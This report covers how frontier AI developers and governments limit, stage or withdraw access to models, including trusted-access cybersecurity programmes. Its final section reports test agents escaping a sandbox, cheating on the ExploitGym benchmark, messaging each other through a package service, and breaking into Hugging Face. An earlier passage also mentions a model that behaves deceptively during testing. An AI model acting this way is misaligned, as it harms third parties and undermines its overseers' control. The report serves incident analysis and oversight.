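# Withdrawing, delaying and staging access to frontier AI models after security findings, compared with government powers to order it

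## Ways a developer or a government can limit access to a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run most of them on servers and sell access rather than copies, so they can hold a model back from the start, or restrict or withdraw it after people have come to rely on it. In 2026 developers offered some of their strongest models only to vetted users, delayed one release and cancelled another over security concerns. In June a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its Claude models for every user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

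Limits on access range from blocking one abusive account to switching a model off worldwide. A developer may impose them on its own judgement, at an official's request, or under a legal order.

### How people reach a model, and who can cut them off

Most people use a model through a chat website or app. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. A tutoring app or a coding tool may run on a model whose name its users never see. Other customers go through a cloud reseller. Anthropic's models, for example, are sold through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own sites. All of these customers are using a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls.

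A developer can close its own chat product and API directly, but not necessarily a reseller's copy of its model. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that resells models, Amazon's staff own and operate the accounts that hold each model, and the developer can neither enter them nor read the logs of what customers ask, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer presumably needs Amazon to cut off access there, and it has less chance of noticing misuse.

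Some developers instead release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers that training produced) so that anyone can download and run the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a host can monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

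Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations as they happen, and review past use for signs of abuse. Each safeguard sometimes fails, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends using several together where the stakes are high.

Safety classifiers do the screening. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests, the company's first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Classifiers can miss dangerous content or block harmless content, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. As a result, users have some reasonable questions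 turned down.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. For example, the model might write one type of attack code but still refuse everything else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours, so an attacker could use it at every step of a break-in. Some jailbreaks yield only harmless material that the safeguards block as a safety margin.

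The severity of a jailbreak is hard to judge. When Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026 that the government had lifted the export controls on its two models, it wrote that the industry had no common measure of severity, and that governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act. Severity depends partly on what attackers can already do without the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate zero on the company's draft scale, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

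### The range of measures

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, introduced the idea that developers should keep a prepared set of restrictions for models already in use. It took many of its controls from earlier work on model evaluation and its response process from cybersecurity, and added a plan for cases where testing before release has missed something.

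Testers cannot try every use of a model, and some dangers appear only when it interacts with other systems or when determined attackers target it. Users can also make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to tools or building it into an agent that works through a task by itself. A deceptive model might behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

The table sets out their measures roughly from mildest to most severe.

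| Measure | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or serves only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of prompts per hour, of users, or of applications built on the model |
| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing |
| Limits on capabilities | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can handle at once, stops customers from retraining it, or tries to train a dangerous skill away |
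| Rollback | Replaces the released version with an earlier one |
| Full withdrawal | Takes the model off the market, powers down its servers, or destroys it |

The ranking is less strict than it looks in a table. O'Brien and colleagues' five categories don't include rollback, which they treat as a fallback for customers who lose the newer model. They also expect developers to mix measures according to the threat, such as filtering for dangerous biological designs, where a single answer can do the harm, and a cap on prompts for disinformation, where the harm comes from volume. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the paper, also places the measures on a spectrum and allows for combining them.

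An approved list is the most flexible of these tools, because a developer can keep serving a power company or an emergency service while cutting off everyone else. It does not always work. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, attackers use a leaked rival model to devise prompts that get past a company's filters faster than its staff can patch them. The company considers serving only its approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

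Several of the same tools apply before a model is public. In staged access, a developer starts with a small approved group and adds users as it checks or reduces the risks. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that the public cannot use. Withholding means delaying or cancelling a model's public release, while withdrawal means removing access that some or all users already have.

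### Four stages of a response, and the reasons to hesitate

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the difficult decisions belong in preparation, when the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, names who may decide, and writes the right to interrupt service into its contracts. One sample threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous version until they had fixed the problem.

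Monitoring draws on usage logs, repeated testing, user complaints and news reports. Its weakness is that too many false alarms lead staff to stop treating alerts as emergencies. During execution, the developer informs the authorities and other companies where necessary, contains the damage, and then works on the cause. Disabling one account may contain an incident within minutes, while repairing the model can take much longer. During recovery, the developer tests the model before returning it to service, ideally with outsiders taking part. It also notifies customers, may offer refunds, and reviews why nobody caught the problem earlier. The paper sets a very high standard for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

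Another of its scenarios shows why a company should decide in advance who can shut a model down. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, and by five the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without waking anyone for permission.

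According to the paper, a company may still hesitate to withdraw a model because doing so breaks the products that customers have built on it. The developer loses revenue, damages its reputation, and may be sued if its contracts promised uninterrupted service. Customers who switch to a competitor may not return, and that competitor may be running a model with the same flaw and be less concerned about it. If open-weight models are about to reach the same level of capability, a withdrawal delays access to that capability only briefly. Competition can also push companies to release models early and rely on emergency measures to address problems that testing missed.

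These were forecasts, and the cases available in 2023 could not test them properly. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had pulled its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for many customers to depend on either. The paper raised the concern that companies would become less willing to pull models as the models spread into other products. Its proposed remedies included backup systems, service credits and a shared insurance pool, modelled on one shipowners use, to cover part of the loss when a company has to pull a model.

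Restrictions of this kind have since become a familiar response to AI failures. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases of reported AI incidents. They had to extend an existing list of risk controls to describe the responses, and one of the categories they added was corrective and restrictive actions. Their data come from media articles, so they show what organisations reportedly did, but not whether the actions happened as announced or helped. Agreed procedures are also still missing, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for tested playbooks on when to revoke API access or return to an earlier version.

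### Chosen, requested or ordered

*Deployment corrections* is mainly about a developer acting on its own plan. It treats governments as partners to alert and possibly as regulators who require such plans, but it lists how to share the authority to start a restriction as an unsolved problem. This matters because the same shutdown can come about in very different ways.

Suppose a company releases a hosted model, and four days later an outside researcher reports a prompt that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to write working attack code. Within four hours, the model is offline for customers everywhere.

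The company may have chosen to withdraw the model. In that case, its security team reproduced the bypass, found that it worked on many kinds of target, and applied the threshold in the response plan. The evidence is the company's own tests and logs. The company can restore the model on Sunday if a new classifier blocks the prompt. If it has judged wrongly, it answers to its customers and perhaps its insurers.

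A government request is an appeal that the developer has no legal duty to comply with. For example, an official might telephone the chief executive and ask for the model to come down over the weekend. The official may have intelligence that attackers already know the prompt, or may only have read the researcher's report. The company can ask for the evidence, offer a milder measure such as limiting access to an approved list of users, or refuse. If it agrees, it can still restore the model whenever it wants, though few executives would do so that weekend without first calling the official.

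A takedown order is a legally binding government instruction whose effect is to remove a model from some or all users. It can cite a statute and take effect immediately. The company must comply even if its engineers think the reported bypass of the model's safeguards is trivial, and it may not know what evidence the agency has seen. Even if the company adds a classifier to block the bypass, it can't restore access until the agency lifts the order or a court sets it aside.

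Developers and officials tend to misjudge the severity of a bypass in opposite directions. A developer loses money for every hour the model is down, so it has a reason to find the bypass minor. An official would be blamed for an attack but loses little from an outage, and so has a reason to find it grave. Without an agreed measure of severity, neither can easily show that the other is mistaken. After a voluntary shutdown, the developer can decide for itself when to restore access, but after an order it must persuade whoever can lift the order.

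American product-safety practice has long distinguished voluntary recalls from those the government requests or orders. According to the *Recalls Background and Definitions* of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a firm may recall a product on its own initiative, at the FDA's request, or under an FDA order authorized by statute. An older FDA manual chapter, *Initiation of a Recall*, sets out a separate procedure for each. Even when a firm starts the recall itself, the FDA reviews the recall strategy and makes its own assessment of the health hazard, so the firm is not the sole judge of the evidence.

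The FDA's experience also shows that a request can be more effective when the agency can follow a refusal with an order. Akin Gump's *A Client's Guide to FDA Recalls* (2019) notes that the agency has rarely had to order a recall because firms usually agree when it asks. An AI developer that refuses a request from an official with no power to order anything risks ill will and bad publicity. That may be enough to change its mind, but the developer can weigh it like any other business risk.

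One outage can also belong to more than one category. If Friday's letter had barred only some of the company's customers, and the company had no quick way to identify them, it might have shut the model off for everybody. The barred customers would have lost access because of the order, and the rest because the company couldn't tell them apart from the barred ones. The company could restore access for the rest without the agency's permission as soon as it had a reliable way to distinguish the two groups.

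## Giving vetted users access first

A developer can lower the odds of an emergency shutdown by staging access, so that fewer people can use the model at first. Sometimes everyone eventually gets the same model, and the early users have only a head start. In other cases, the public version keeps stricter safeguards than the version for vetted users.

Giving vetted users a head start is of little use if they fix little before the public release. Giving them lasting access to a less restricted version depends on the public version's safeguards, because both versions have the same dangerous abilities, and on the checks that keep the wrong people from using the less restricted one.

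An early example of staged release was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI feared people would use for fake news and spam. In 2019, OpenAI published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The stages mostly limited the size of the model rather than who could use it, and OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was published because anyone could download the weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) argues for keeping models on servers and letting people use them under controls that the developer can adjust. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places staged release on a scale from fully closed systems to fully open ones.

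These ideas were familiar by 2026, but companies still sold most of their best models to anyone who would pay. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called Anthropic's Project Glasswing a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to make generally available because of its skill at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Another was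 in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to find such flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners were Apple, Microsoft, Google and AWS, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking company Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

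On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before using the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

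In the same June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it announced that it had them, but outsiders had no way to see what had improved in that week. Anthropic had signaled the change on May 28, when it said it expected to offer models of this class to all customers within weeks.

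### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9 Anthropic launched a successor to Mythos Preview under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. This turned the preview's restricted access into a lasting division between vetted users and the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted.

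Safety classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. But according to the newsletter Natural20, programmers who used the API received a blocked response unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

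Unlike an outright refusal, the fallback still gives a nurse with an innocent question a competent answer, while an attacker gets only what the older model could already provide. It works only if the classifiers detect the request, so Anthropic had people attack them before launch. An external bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner tried harmful single-message requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first session. Anthropic conceded that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough for it to catch them before anyone used them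 at scale.

To help it do so, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic through cloud resellers. It said it would not train new models on the data and would log every time an employee looked at it. Business customers used to having nothing stored had to give that up to use the model.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. By August 7 it had rewritten the classifier's rules and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional drug developers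 could not rely on Fable 5.

The US export-control order took both models offline from June 12 until access began to return at the end of the month. On August 21 Anthropic added another way to share Mythos 5's abilities, through security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from users who can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a patch can't ask the model to write an attack, so these products can serve companies that Anthropic has never vetted, as long as the products themselves have no gaps.

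### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began vetting security users two months before Glasswing, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer planning to patch a program or from someone planning to attack it. Because the wording is the same in both cases, OpenAI decided to consider who was asking.

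In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused fewer requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them. OpenAI invited people to apply, whereas Anthropic had itself chosen the 50 or so organisations it admitted.

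*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of what each level of access changed. A user asks for working attack code for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. For a user in the trusted programme, the same model writes the attack code and a practice server to run it on, but declines to try the attack on a live website. The restricted variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, builds a tool to do that. OpenAI had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

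In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security initiative that CyberScoop called a more open but still gated alternative to Mythos. On August 10 OpenAI split it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. The new Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was built on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates across all the leading models.

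OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue made little difference because it removes the filters around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. Daybreak Red users face neither the filters nor the refusals on most of these requests, so the protection against misuse depends largely on knowing who they are and monitoring what they do.

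The checks have grown stricter over the year. OpenAI now requires individuals to pass an identity check, have a paid plan and use at least one physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login and that a fake login page can't copy. New individual members needed a key from September 1, and existing ones had until October 1. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they also need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5.

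Anthropic's own application scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, now has a similar design. It has had three tiers since October 6, and Glasswing members are moving into the highest. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's rules. "Penetration test" in the table means an attack that the system's owner has authorised.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main checks |
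|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Photo ID or business registration; organisations must also attest to secure logins and access keys replaced weekly |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests and writing attack code | Evidence of past testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
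| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The Red Team security controls, managed devices and a joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models, but not the strongest | Identity check and physical key for individuals, separate onboarding for organisations |
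| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests and research with specialised models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access requests within two days and Red Team Access requests within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target time for decisions on the top tier.

Members must also accept monitoring. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data, and staff may review what the automated systems flag. Most Amazon Bedrock customers can't join for now because Bedrock does not yet support that kind of human review. This limitation results from the arrangement that keeps developers from reading a reseller's logs.

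OpenAI took the vetting approach further with GPT-6 Cyber. The company's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures: working attacks for 948 Linux flaws, more than five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, and 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws of high severity. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links capabilities to required safeguards. That is one level above the High rating of its previous security model. Only a small number of customers got access at first because of concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing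 alarm*.

### Other developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most developed public programmes for giving vetted users access first. Google took part in Glasswing as a user of Anthropic's model. Earlier, in April 2025, it offered selected organisations its own experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, for research, but this was a limited trial without the tiers and published entry rules that Anthropic and OpenAI now have. xAI does not appear to run a comparable public scheme.

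Such schemes suit models that the developer hosts, as Meta's experience shows. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers approved case by case. Someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not take the copies back. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, so they cannot limit those models to approved users. These developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse, but anyone who downloads the model can try to undo the refusal training.

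Other developers limit what staging at two American companies can achieve. Anthropic expected many others to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months of June 2026, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. On that estimate, defenders had until between December 2026 and June 2027 to prepare.

### What defenders did with the head start

Six weeks in, Anthropic published the first results in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

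The Firefox result is good evidence for staging. Mozilla owns the code and employs people who can repair it, so its early access led to fixes that reached users. Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Anthropic saw the same pattern with a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, which businesses used to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed that speed largely to the businesses fixing their own code.

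The results were much worse for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high rating. By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

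The drop from flaws reported to flaws patched is even steeper across all levels of severity. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 projects by the same date. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, which is 6% of the disclosed flaws and 0.4% of everything the scan had reported. By September, the security researcher Patrick Garrity, in the magazine Dark Reading, put the share of discovered flaws that Anthropic had disclosed at only 10%, and the share that anyone had fixed at under 1%.

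Anthropic gave several reasons for the low count in May. The industry usually allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, and that period had barely started. Some maintainers patch quietly, which makes fixes hard to count. Anthropic also acknowledged adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

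The first of those reasons was much weaker by September. The under-1% figure is an imperfect measure, because the total includes minor flaws and unchecked reports, and partners rarely publish fixes to their own products. Even so, it suggests that early access gave open-source projects far more reports than fixes. Admitting another hundred organisations to search for flaws would not help those projects much unless some of the organisations also wrote patches. Anthropic's later spending reflects this. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and patch flaws.

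A backlog of unreported flaws is also dangerous because it could be stolen. In May Anthropic held 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have been worse, since attackers could have generated such a list themselves. Staging therefore gave defenders time, and large companies with their own security staff made the best use of it, but nobody has shown how many attacks it prevented. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* made a similar point about OpenAI's claim that the window for defence was closing, calling it a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet.

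### Unauthorised users and doubts about the model

Rachel Metz of Bloomberg News reported on April 21 that members of a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had got around the restrictions on Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. They reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies workers to train AI models. A few curious intruders are a much smaller problem than a public release, and a developer can cut off unauthorised users of a hosted model once it notices them. But a determined intelligence service might have used the same gap more carefully.

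The later entry rules reduce the chance of another leak. Access keys that expire within a week are of little use to someone who finds them in an old breach, and background checks and company-controlled devices make an insider leak harder. But each additional member adds staff and contractors whose accounts an attacker might steal.

Some security experts doubted that the model was special enough to justify restricting access. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic public-relations move and rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He found it strange that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Other critics looked at particular results. In one outside test, all eight open-source models tried, including a small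 one that was very cheap to run, also identified one of the headline flaws. In Anthropic's own tests on Firefox, Mythos Preview took control in 72.4% of attempts, but in under 5% once the testers removed the two easiest bugs.

Anthropic says it withheld details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would help attackers. For many of the flaws, it instead published cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents describing them. Once a fix is out, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had the description in April. Anthropic can also point to outside evidence of the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla's engineers had to judge each Firefox flaw real before they fixed it.

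Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors at completing attacks and at finding large numbers of security flaws, but cheaper models could find some of the same flaws. Attackers already had those cheaper models, so the more of these flaws the models could find, the less protection came from restricting access to Mythos Preview.

### Who gets in and who is left out

Vetting also gives a private company a say in who is protected. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that competitive advantage in security, which used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were in Glasswing from the first day. A smaller rival that had to wait was at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Brett Goldstein made a similar complaint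 in The New York Times on behalf of individuals and small teams.

Nationality also affected who got access. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and other large American banks began testing the model after a meeting with the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve. European banks without access looked for alternatives, and the French company Mistral AI began developing a model for them. At a conference in Singapore, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, and the company declined.

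Both companies have answered the complaint mainly by widening access. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI writes of "democratizing access" to defensive tools for trusted users, and by September 3 it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it then committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States, for water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. Anthropic lets independent researchers and volunteer maintainers apply for its lowest tier. These offers help with cost and waiting times, but they don't reach freelance testers who need the strongest tools, because neither company accepts applications from individuals for those tiers.

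They also don't change who decides. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI warns that a purchase contract doesn't guarantee entry. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. Some of this discretion makes sense, because a developer that suspects a member of planning an attack can't wait for a hearing. Choosing which hospital or power company gets early access is seldom that urgent, and someone else could do it. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. For now, Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the company's top tier, so one state helps decide whom the programme admits.

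## Handling and disclosing a security incident

Vetting customers does not prevent incidents caused by a developer's own experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards itself to measure how well its models could hack, and no customer had jailbroken a model.

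After an incident like this, the developer has to contain the damage, repair the cause, and decide whom to tell, when, and how much to publish. Warnings are most useful early on, when the developer knows least about what happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct access to the internet. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took the test, with reduced safeguards.

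According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out through an unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on dozens of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

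The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by illegitimate means. They kept going because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got it, but it did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

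Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. Even Anthropic's two-day target for approving access at its lowest tier would be slow for a company under attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

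### Warnings before the alert

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

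The announcement came quickly, two days after the alert, but staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents, and also saw cases of unauthorised internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

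On July 4, the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the flaw and told JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

The July repair fixed a software bug, but the agents continued the behaviour that had led them to it. OpenAI says the leaders handling that outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen some of the activity in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have prompted a response.

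None of these warnings appeared in the first announcement, which OpenAI (2026) labelled preliminary. That post also called the research model "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI clarified that it had never intended to release the model. In the same update, it disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the attack. The first post alerted other defenders quickly, but it was a poor basis for judging OpenAI's conduct.

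OpenAI wrote that it had told Hugging Face and the software vendor, and that it would keep notifying the owners of other services. It did not mention telling any public authority. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

### What OpenAI stopped and what it left running

On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the test environment's outside connections and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 it reported having shut down all work on the research model and closely related models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found and shut down another version it had overlooked.

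Although only a few employees had ever used this model, OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find every running version. Responders evidently had no quick way to stop everything of one kind. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task.

OpenAI's more expensive decision was to pause reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI later paused its next model, Astra.

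Customers kept access to GPT-5.6 throughout. OpenAI justified this by saying that the commercial version runs with protections that the test version lacked. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is decent evidence for keeping the model available in ChatGPT, but weaker evidence for keeping it available through the API, where programmers supply their own instructions and software and rely more on OpenAI's classifiers.

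OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders reviewed a real alert and decided the test could continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop the test if they had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can approve a restart, the decision that went wrong on July 7.

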